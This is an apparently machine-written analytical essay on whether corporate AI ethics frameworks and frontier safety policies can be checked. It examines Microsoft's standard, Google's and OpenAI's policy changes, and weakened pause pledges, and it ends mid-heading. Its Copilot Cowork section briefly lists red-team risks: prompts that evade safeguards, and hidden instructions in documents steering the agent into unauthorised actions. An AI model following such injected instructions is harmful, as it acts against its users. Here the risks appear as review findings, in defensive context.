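# Corporate AI ethics frameworks and whether their promises can be checked

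## What a corporate AI ethics framework contains

A corporate AI ethics framework consists of a company's published principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and the internal rules, reviews, documents and bodies meant to turn them into decisions about particular products. The principles are short and typically promise that the company's systems will be fair, safe and transparent, and that someone will answer for them. Outsiders can read the principles and some of the documents but see little of the reviews, so they have trouble judging whether the promises affect what the company builds.

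### How company principles spread

AI principles became common from about 2016. That year Google, IBM, Microsoft and other large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI, which develops best practices and whose members pledge to uphold its tenets. By early 2021, 24 companies with substantial in-house AI expertise had committed to principles, according to *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021). Nineteen had written their own, and the other five had only joined the Partnership. The count leaves out Chinese companies and any that publish mainly in a language other than English, so the true number was higher. Of the nineteen companies that wrote their own principles, sixteen covered at least four of these five subjects: fairness, transparency, security, privacy and accountability.

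Companies had several reasons to write ethics frameworks. De Laat points to public concern about the pace of AI development and the social and moral problems that came with it. Staff also put pressure on companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google published its AI principles that June. Companies also expected governments to regulate AI. Critics suspected them of using principles to avoid regulation, which critics call ethics washing, although about ten companies publicly asked for government regulation, mostly of high-risk uses.

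Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that 11% of businesses have no responsible AI policy, down from 24%. It also found that nearly all leading developers publish their models' scores on capability tests, while few publish scores on tests of responsible behaviour. An outsider therefore learns very little from the existence of a framework and has to look at what it contains.

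### From a principle to a requirement

Microsoft is a useful example because it has published several layers of its framework. The top layer consists of six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft gives each about a sentence. For transparency, it is "AI systems should be understandable", and for accountability, "People should be accountable for AI systems." It is hard to imagine a product that would plainly violate either principle.

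The level below the principles is an internal standard, a rulebook for the teams that build products. Microsoft wrote its first Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and replaced it in 2022. According to Microsoft (2022), the second version divides each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, which are steps a team must take. Some requirements come with tools and practices. The standard has seventeen goals.

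One fairness goal in Microsoft (2022) is a similar quality of service for different demographic groups. The document goes beyond the principle of fairness by setting out steps for meeting this goal. The team first identifies the groups that might get worse service. It chooses its measurements and writes down the largest difference between groups it aims to allow, along with any minimum performance level for all groups. It then tests the system, works to reduce the gaps, and records any "justifiable factors", such as background noise in speech recognition, that explain the remaining gaps. Finally, it tells customers about remaining differences that may exceed the target.

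A team that follows this procedure will learn things about its product that it would not otherwise know. But the team picks the number itself, and missing it does not automatically stop the release. Under the human oversight goal in Microsoft's Standard, a team that misses its release criteria consults its reviewers and documents a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. This rule is closer to "comply or explain" in corporate governance than to a safety limit.

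Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard again. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a version with one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for outside applications that it deploys. The chapter for developers separates models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply, plus scenario requirements for particular cases, such as when a system is agentic, meaning that it plans and carries out several steps on its own. Microsoft can revise a scenario without rewriting the whole Standard. The 2022 text is therefore a good guide to the method, but it may not match today's exact rules.

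Microsoft's decision about releasing Copilot Cowork illustrates the remaining layers. Cowork is an AI agent inside Microsoft 365, the company's office software. When a user describes a task, it sends the emails, books the meetings or edits the files. Microsoft had to decide whether to release software that can act in a person's name, and with what restraints. The principle that people should be accountable does not settle this. Under the Standard, Cowork must meet the requirements for applications and, because it acts on its own, those for agents.

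### The checklist, and what a ticked box records

Before building a system, the team fills in an impact assessment, a form about what the system is for and whom it could harm. In the template that Microsoft (2022) published, the team lists the people whom the system affects and describes the possible benefits and harms for each. For other questions, the team chooses from a set of descriptions. The five descriptions of the role of humans range from people who only respond to alerts to a system that "will not proceed unless a person approves". An agent that always waits for approval before sending an email would fit the last description, but one that sometimes relies on permission given earlier would be harder to place.

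Three yes-or-no questions on the form cover what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses: whether the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Under the 2022 Standard, a team that answers yes to any of them must report the system to the Office of Responsible AI, the company's central team for these matters. The form also has a yes/no box for each of the seventeen goals, and a team that marks an optional goal as not applicable must explain why.

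A ticked box records that somebody gave an answer. This helps because people forget things under deadline, and a form makes them consider a question while the design can still change. It also leaves a record for anyone who later investigates a failure. But it isn't evidence that the answer was right. The sign-off on Microsoft's template illustrates this limit. At minimum, the manager in charge of the product should verify that the assessment is complete, and reviewers confirm that the document benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise. The sign-off doesn't require anyone to state that the remaining harms are acceptable.

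Incentives are also a problem, because the people who want to launch the product supply the answers that determine how much scrutiny it gets. Microsoft now has employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign the product a set of requirements. Microsoft reports that it has added quality control to this step. Factual questions leave less room for optimism than open ones, but a wrong answer can still result in lighter requirements, and only someone with access to the internal files could discover the error.

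### Review, release and the power to refuse

Cowork went through a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft cites Cowork's agentic capabilities as the reason but does not say which of the three triggers it met. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and identified several main risks. Users might write prompts that get around the agent's safeguards, or a web page or document might contain hidden instructions that the agent would follow. The agent might also produce harmful content or make mistakes.

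The product team tested for these problems and added safeguards. Cowork can access only data that the user can already access, it flags suspected hidden instructions, and it refuses requests to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to early users in late March 2026 and to everyone in June. The company reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" across the risk areas, but it gives neither a figure nor a baseline for comparison.

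The importance of a review body depends largely on whether it can block a project. Microsoft's 2022 Standard required teams to obtain all necessary approvals before development, and the current chapter on outside applications prohibits deployments in a "Restricted Use" category. A Sensitive Use review of an outside application, however, determines whether the team needs to take additional steps. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Microsoft's account of its release process includes no count of refusals.

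The missing count of refusals would be useful, but it would need careful interpretation. Zero refusals could mean that the reviewers approve everything, or that the review is working well because teams expect a refusal and drop their worst ideas first. The number of reviews alone measures only how much reviewing takes place.

Who oversees the reviewers also matters. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council meets quarterly under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including sales and engineering. A committee of the board of directors also follows the programme. These people are all insiders who have the authority to stop a product but also have commercial reasons to ship it.

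### Published documentation and outside assurance

The next layer is what the company tells customers and the public. For Cowork, this is Microsoft's *Application card*, which describes the product's intended uses, tests and known limits. It warns that Cowork may misread vague instructions and that users should treat the documents it produces as drafts. It also names the underlying models, which come from Anthropic. The card lists nine kinds of safety test, including whether an attacker could manipulate the agent into unauthorised actions, and describes what good and bad results would look like. However, it gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much of each problem Microsoft found.

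The card's most useful statement is that Cowork pauses and shows the user a preview before any sensitive action, such as sending an email. The user can choose "Don't ask again" for one type of action, and the choice lapses when the conversation ends. According to the transparency report, however, Cowork needs explicit approval only if the user "did not already give permission in the initial instructions", so the original request may count as consent. If a user writes "summarise this and email it to the team", a preview should appear on the card's account but perhaps not on the report's. Any customer can find out by trying it, but the six principles can't be tested this way.

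The last layer is outside assurance, in which someone other than the company examines the system or the organisation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, for a portfolio that includes Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cowork is part of that product line, but the announcement does not say whether the certificate covers it. Microsoft also hires outside firms to attack its systems and has testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain, but its account of Cowork names only Microsoft's own testers.

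### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of the same companies publish a second kind of document, a frontier safety framework. This is a policy on severe risks from the most advanced models, such as help with building biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers, which followed from voluntary commitments that companies made around an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The two kinds of document are distinct, and a company can have one without the other. IBM, as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records, signed the Seoul commitments and summarised its general AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and keeps an index of these policies.)

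The main difference is that a frontier framework covers a few dangerous capabilities and attaches an action to each level of danger, while an ethics principle covers every product and has no trigger for action. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. Microsoft first runs general tests for early signs of these. If a model shows any, staff examine it more closely and rate each capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards before deployment. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

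This commitment is much more definite than "AI systems should be understandable", but it still leaves the company a lot of discretion, because the thresholds are qualitative and Microsoft's own experts decide whether to bring in outside evaluators.

Corporate ethics frameworks and frontier safety policies increasingly overlap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, as a feature the safety policies share, and Microsoft's ethics Standard now has requirements for frontier models that lead teams to the same expectations as its separate frontier framework. Someone who wants to check a promise of "safety" or "accountability" may therefore have to read both kinds of document. The version also matters, because a promise in one version may be gone from the next. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of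 Anthropic's frontier policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

### Accountability and the four conditions

Nearly every framework promises accountability, but testing that promise requires a definition. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives a widely applicable one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which he wrote about the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

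Each part of the definition excludes something that people often call accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. A company that publishes a transparency report chooses what to include and does not have to answer follow-up questions. Consultation is not enough either, because it comes before the decision and accountability comes after. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave the penalty to parliament.

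Applied to a company's promise, this gives four conditions:

1. The promise could be shown false. A forum cannot judge conduct against a promise that any conduct would satisfy.
2. Outsiders can see the evidence. Without it they cannot question the company's explanation.
3. An independent party judges. This is stricter than Bovens, who would accept a boss as a forum. An outsider who relies on a promise has less reason to trust a judge who shares the company's interest in the answer.
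4. A breach has a cost. Otherwise the company has merely provided information.

Consider two sentences that a company might publish about a speech-recognition product. The first is "We value fairness." The second is "On 1 March 2027, on the test recordings we have published, our error rates for men and for women will differ by no more than two percentage points." (Whether an error gap is the right measure of fairness is a separate and difficult matter.)

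| Condition | "We value fairness" | The sentence with a gap, a test and a date |
|---|---|---|
| Could be shown false | No; any result is compatible with it | Yes; error rates of 6% and 9% would break it |
| Outsiders can see the evidence | No; it points to no evidence | Yes, provided they can run the product on the recordings |
| An independent party judges | No; there is nothing definite to judge | Only if someone outside the company runs or checks the test |
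| A breach has a cost | No; nothing would count as a breach | Only if a contract, a law or public reaction supplies one |

The second sentence is far better, but precision alone meets only the first condition. The other three depend on who has access, who runs the test, and what happens if the company fails it.

Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires teams to write something very like the second sentence, with a measurement and a maximum gap, in their internal records. Microsoft publishes the first kind of sentence on its principles page and notifies customers if a remaining gap may exceed the target. Cowork's approval prompt does better on the second condition, and arguably the third, because any customer or researcher can send a test email and see whether the preview appears. The card includes no consequence for Microsoft if the preview fails to appear.

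## What the published principles say, and how they have changed

Published AI principles closely resemble one another, and most are so general that nothing a company does could contradict them. The clearest exceptions are promises not to do something, such as build weapons or keep developing a model that has become too dangerous. Since 2024, several of the largest developers have removed such promises or added conditions to them.

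### What researchers found by reading the documents

The usual baseline is *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. They found 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Private companies wrote about 23% of these and government agencies about 21%. The researchers coded the text by hand and grouped the codes under eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Human dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6.

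The agreement was weaker than these counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues also found that the writers differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Under justice, for example, some writers wanted to prevent bias in data, while others wanted people to be able to challenge a decision, so a company could face different requirements from two documents that both count towards the 68.

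De Laat used this inventory as the main source for a list of 24 AI companies committed to principles. For the 19 that had written their own, de Laat sorted each company's wording under five headings, with a sixth for broader aims such as benefiting society. All 19 promised fairness, 18 promised transparency, 17 promised security or safety, 13 promised privacy and 13 promised accountability. De Laat warns that the principles look alike partly because companies use the same words for different things. A company that promises transparency might mean it will explain how a system reached a prediction, show which inputs mattered most, or tell a person what would have changed the result.

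The companies agreed about values but mostly did not say what they would refuse to build. De Laat's table of their wording has nineteen entries, and only three exclude particular uses of AI, apart from general promises to avoid bias and the like. Google excluded systems that cause overall harm or injure people, illegitimate surveillance, and uses that violate international law or human rights. Element AI, a Canadian company, excluded offensive weapons for the military and police, and Unity, which makes software for video games, excluded the manipulation of users. The table condenses longer documents, so it may omit some prohibitions.

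De Laat could not determine from coding the principles whether anyone followed them, so de Laat also searched the web for signs of implementation. The search led to the conclusion that about three of the largest companies had taken valuable steps, especially by developing and releasing software tools. This is better evidence than the principles themselves, although a web search mostly finds work that companies choose to publicise.

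A more recent review, *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), covers 54 AI ethics declarations from 2017 to 2025. Of these, 45 are national and nine come from international or multi-stakeholder bodies, such as the OECD and the European Union, so none are company principles. One researcher took the principles from the part of each declaration that lists them and marked each principle as present or absent. The main finding is "universal adoption" (100%) of societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy, compared with 75% for transparency and security.

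The review compares four regions and counts a principle as dominant in a region if more than half of that region's declarations include it. The 100% therefore appears to mean that a principle was dominant in all four regions, and the 75% that it was dominant in three. A principle could reach 100% even if nearly half of the declarations left it out.

The coding also makes the declarations look more alike than they are. The researcher merged several terms, including "do no harm" and "beneficence", into the two categories of societal and environmental well-being. Jobin and colleagues had counted avoiding harm and doing good separately, and found avoiding harm in 60 documents but doing good in only 41. This matters because a company can promise that its products will benefit society without promising that they will harm nobody. The review also chose its national declarations because they were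 prominent in earlier comparisons, so it cannot independently confirm those comparisons.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (January 2026) is a case study of OpenAI's public documents. The researchers separated documents for general readers from those for academics, coded ethical themes by hand, and used software to identify topics and track changes in vocabulary over time. They found that OpenAI wrote mainly about safety and risk and rarely used the ethical frameworks and terms common among academics and advocates.

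This could mean that OpenAI neglects matters that "safety" does not obviously cover, such as whether a product works equally well for different groups. But a company can also test for bias and report the results as safety work. A study of vocabulary cannot tell which is happening, because the wording would be the same in both cases.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest prominent example is a set of ten AI principles published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs. The principles are named after the Scottish estate where King Charles III met AI leaders in September. According to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks whose participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic,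 Microsoft and Amazon.

The text runs to five pages (Faisal, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, 2026). Each heading has a set of "practical implications", some of which appear in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Judging by the headings and the details reporters relay, only one of the ten principles comes close to meeting the first condition, that a promise could be shown false.

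| Principle | Could conduct show it false? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is an essential engine of human progress | No. It is a claim about the value of AI, so no company can break it. |
| 2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense | No. A company that releases a model and one that delays it could both claim to be prudent. |
| 3. AI must serve human beings and the environment | No. It has no measure of service and no rule for when people's interests conflict with the environment's. |
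| 4. Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable | Barely. Faisal reports that nobody should gain unchecked power through AI, but there is no test for "unchecked". |
| 5. Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate | Partly. Faisal reports that decisions to kill, convict, or deny care or freedom must stay with a human. |
| 6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital | No. It sets the scope of the other nine. |
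| 7. AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design | Not as worded. Language models still make false statements, so this is either already false or only an aim. |
| 8. The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly | No. It does not define a fair share. |
| 9. AI should create more opportunities for fulfilling and dignified work | No. Faisal mentions protecting entry-level roles, which someone could count, but no company promises a number. |
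| 10. AI should help more young and disadvantaged people to benefit from education | No. It has no target or date, and it does not name anyone who must act. |

A little detail makes the fifth principle much easier to check. A court that let software convict a defendant would plainly violate it. Thesis9 reports that the principle also implies that people affected by high-stakes decisions involving AI, for instance in medicine, the courts or schools, should be able to appeal to a human. An outsider could check whether a hospital or school offers such an appeal.

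Even the most testable of the ten principles has two difficulties. A human might approve hundreds of the software's recommendations a day without reading them, and it is unclear whether those decisions have "stayed" with a human. Also, it is mostly courts, hospitals and governments that convict people or decide who gets medical care, not the companies at Dumfries House. The principle therefore mainly constrains organisations other than the AI developers that helped to write it, except where a developer sells a system for such decisions.

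News reports also disagree about what the companies did. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that firms including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to the principles. Thesis9 calls the companies signatories. Faisal also describes an agreement but adds that there is no list of signatories. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that company representatives took part in the talks and attended the launch. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) refers only to guidelines "developed with" the companies.

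The most direct source is the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Ditchley describes people from the companies as participants and contributors, and it quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as welcoming the principles. Taking part in the talks or welcoming the principles does not commit a company to them as signing would, and a participant in confidential talks may have argued against a sentence that a critic later quotes. The King acknowledged that there had been disagreement.

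Ditchley states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system" and that the principles offer "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices". It would therefore be unfair to criticise the text for lacking penalties. The first condition is still a fair test, because nobody can judge a choice against a limit without knowing where the limit is. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, similarly said in Ditchley's announcement that engineers still have to turn the principles into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

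### Google's principles in 2018 and 2025

Google's 2018 principles were more specific than most because they included four prohibitions under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". In February 2025, Google replaced these prohibitions and its seven objectives with three broader principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new text still covers most of the old subjects, but it omits two of the prohibitions.

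| Google in June 2018 | Google in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Be socially beneficial | Develop systems where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | Use design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to avoid unfair bias |
| Be built and tested for safety | Similar, with a promise to invest in safety research and share what Google learns |
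| Be accountable to people, with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback; no mention of explanation or appeal |
| Incorporate privacy design principles, including notice and consent | Promote privacy and security, and respect intellectual property |
| Uphold high standards of scientific excellence | Similar, under bold innovation |
| Make AI available for uses that accord with the principles | Help others to build tools and to use AI responsibly |
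| Will not pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, benefits must substantially outweigh it | Only the weighing of benefits and risks remains |
| Will not pursue weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | Removed |
| Will not pursue surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Removed |
| Will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight should align systems with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |

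The weapons clause met the first condition reasonably well, since Google would have broken it by building a weapon. But it was narrower than many people assumed. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, so Google could have argued that software for analysing drone footage had a different purpose. Google also said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

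Google also changed its clause on human rights, though less obviously. In 2018 it promised not to pursue technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2025 it promised "appropriate" oversight intended to align its systems with those principles. If one of those systems then contributed to an abuse, Google could cite the oversight as evidence that it had kept its promise.

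James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research subject into a general technology that billions of people use. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They called for companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

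Critics focused on what Google had removed. Human Rights Watch objected that a leading company had abandoned red lines it had set for itself, and anyone can check this by comparing the two versions. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of many people at the company and that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people. The new text permits such work but does not show that Google has begun it.

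If armed forces are going to use AI anyway, a democracy may be safer when its best engineers help with the work. This is a serious argument for Google to supply some military systems under stated limits. It does not explain why Google also removed the limit on surveillance, or why it did not replace the weapons ban with a narrower one, such as a ban on weapons that select and attack people without human approval.

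### Other bans on military use

OpenAI had changed its usage policy, the rules that customers must follow, a year earlier. Until January 2024 the policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept reported that month that OpenAI had deleted "military and warfare". Customers still could not use its models to develop weapons or injure people, but an army could now use them for other tasks. OpenAI said that it wanted universal rules that were easy to remember, and that some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with a US defence research agency, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms maker, on systems to defend against drones.

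The revision draws a reasonable distinction, because the old ban would have treated translating an army's medical manual the same as choosing a target. But it also made the boundary harder to check, because outsiders can often learn from public contracts whether a company has a military customer, but can much less easily find out what a soldier types into a chatbot.

The acceptable use policy for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, barred military and warfare applications. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, but kept the ban for everyone else. Meta argued, much as Google did three months later, that American models should help keep the United States and its allies ahead of their rivals.

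Developers have moved in different directions on some promises. Anthropic has supplied its models to US defence and intelligence agencies, but with restrictions. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic kept these written limits despite considerable harm to itself, but in the same week it abandoned its best-known safety promise.

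### Pledges to pause development

That promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever their capabilities outran its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. It was also unusually testable, because the policy linked levels of capability to particular safeguards, and training a more capable model without the matching safeguards would have broken the promise.

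Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the unconditional pause. According to Time magazine, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of these reports, and a public "roadmap" of safety goals.

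Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found that tests could not yet show clearly whether a model had crossed some of the thresholds. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparency but took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities.

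The other three developers made related changes or wrote similar conditions into their first versions. Like Anthropic, they all revise these policies often, so the version from a given date may not match the current wording.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI promised not to continue developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, it still promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

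Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) included the option of pausing development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind issued a second version in February 2025, on the same day that Google published its new AI principles. The company now described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, on the grounds that they would benefit society much less if other developers did not adopt them.

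Meta promised in its Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival had already released a model that gave an attacker the same help, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and the promise to stop might never apply.

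All four companies thus came to link their own restraint to what others do, and the reasoning has some merit. If one careful developer stops and its rivals do not, a less careful one may introduce the same dangerous capability a few months later. The careful developer would also lose revenue, staff and influence over regulation.

The weakness appears when every company reasons this way. Suppose five developers each promise to pause unless a rival presses ahead. All five can press ahead, each pointing to the other four, without breaking their promises. An outsider could not tell this race from one in which nobody had promised anything. A condition about the company's own beliefs, such as whether it considers itself the leader, is even harder to check. OpenAI's clause is better in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to make a public acknowledgement, and outsiders can see whether it has.

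The AI Safety Index also recorded this retreat in its public scorecard of developers, but not every company has retreated. Microsoft's 2026 framework still includes a promise to pause, although the company's own experts judge when that promise applies.

### When revising a promise is reasonable

Companies present changes like these as learning, and this defence has some merit. Google wrote its first principles before chatbots became a mass product, and Anthropic chose its thresholds before anyone had much experience of testing for them. A company would not make anyone safer by keeping to a rule it knew was mistaken. And if critics treated every revision as a betrayal, companies would learn to publish only promises they would never need to revise, such as "prudence at the frontier is common sense".

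The defence is more convincing when the company has learned something about the subject of the promise, as Anthropic did when it found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Google argued that competition had increased, not that AI weapons or surveillance had turned out to be less harmful than it believed in 2018. But a promise of restraint is useful mainly when restraint puts a company at a disadvantage, and companies knew they had competitors when they made these promises.

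Anthropic can reply, in part, that it learned something about competition. It had hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar limits. Several companies published frameworks, but no binding rules followed that would have made them pause together. This is a reason to doubt the original plan. Still, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and published its doubts, but it chose the option that left it free to continue.

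How openly a company changes its principles also matters. Anthropic published its reasons and keeps earlier versions of its policy available. Google announced its update in a blog post that did not list what it had removed. OpenAI said its January 2024 revision made the policy clearer, and a journalist had to point out that the ban on military use was gone. A company has not really revised its promise in the open if the public can discover the change only by comparing the old and new versions line by line.

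Openness about revisions has a limit, because people act on promises before companies revise them. An engineer may have joined Anthropic because of the 2023 pledge, and a legislator may have decided that regulation could wait. A good explanation in 2026 does not undo either decision. A company could reduce this problem by announcing changes several months before they take effect, or by letting an independent body reject them. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting a trust that appoints some of the directors. That is more than most companies require, but nobody outside the company's own governance can block a revision.

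Comparing texts shows what a company promised and when it withdrew the promise, but not what it did in the meantime. Google's ban on weapons stood for more than six years, but its wording alone cannot show whether it ever stopped a project. Its removal also does not prove that Google has since built a weapon. A text can also be misleading about current practice, as when Llama's acceptable use policy still prohibited military applications on the day Meta offered the model to the US military.

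## The charge that voluntary ethics mainly reassures, and how it has been tested

Critics have long suspected that companies publish AI principles mainly to reassure the public and regulators, while building much what they would have built anyway. They call this ethics washing, after greenwashing, in which a company advertises a concern for the environment that its conduct does not match. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, compared academic definitions of the term and found that they commonly describe a company that signals a commitment to ethics but whose behaviour or intentions fall short of it. They base their own definition on behaviour alone, because outsiders can observe it. Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but makes no ethical claims is not ethics washing, while a company that makes such claims can be, even if everyone who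 wrote its principles was sincere.

The charge combines several claims. Critics argue that voluntary principles delay law, that principles cannot guide people who have no professional duties and face no sanctions, and that companies use ethics to turn political questions about AI into technical ones. These claims need different evidence, because any of them could be true without the others. For example, a company might follow its principles faithfully and still persuade a legislature that no law is needed.

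### Do voluntary principles delay law?

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new form of industry self-regulation, an easy option for governments that could not or would not make rules. Wagner described a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for that.

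Wagner's main example is the European Commission, which was then planning ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not apply the Charter itself to AI. People can go to court over a fundamental right but not over a voluntary guideline derived from one. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not specify what would trigger it. Wagner concluded that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often, and publicly, before the Commission made them binding.

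The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts who wrote those guidelines, made a similar charge. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that 23 of the experts came from companies, or 26 including lobbying associations, and that only four were ethics specialists. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger said that industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". The final guidelines, published in April 2019, refer to "tensions" that developers should weigh and document.

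Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation in the group, also said that industry members played down the risks. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association, got the red lines removed. The association's head declined to comment, so this account comes from one side, but anyone can confirm that the final text has no red lines.

Metzinger concluded more broadly that companies cultivate ethical debates to postpone legislation. According to Times Higher Education, he also told university leaders that technology firms were funding academic research on AI ethics to create an illusion of action. The best evidence of an actual delay is that the group, which also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, suspended that discussion in November 2018 because the guidelines were running late. This delayed the discussion by some months, and there is no sign that anyone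 planned it.

The usual reply is that soft rules can be a first draft of law. Metzinger partly agreed. Haggstrom (2019) reports in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He thought they could be a first draft of a global agreement.

Later events give the reply some support. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the guidelines, and three of the red lines Metzinger lists reappear in the Act in some form. It bans harmful kinds of social scoring, bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The fourth does not, because the Act exempts military systems.

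But the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines. When the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, as reported in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The guidelines may have both served as a draft of the law and delayed it, but no one can observe what would have happened without them.

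*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, models how regulators, activists and companies interact. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Whether the saving justifies the delay would depend on how much harm people suffer in the meantime.

### Experiments on support for regulation

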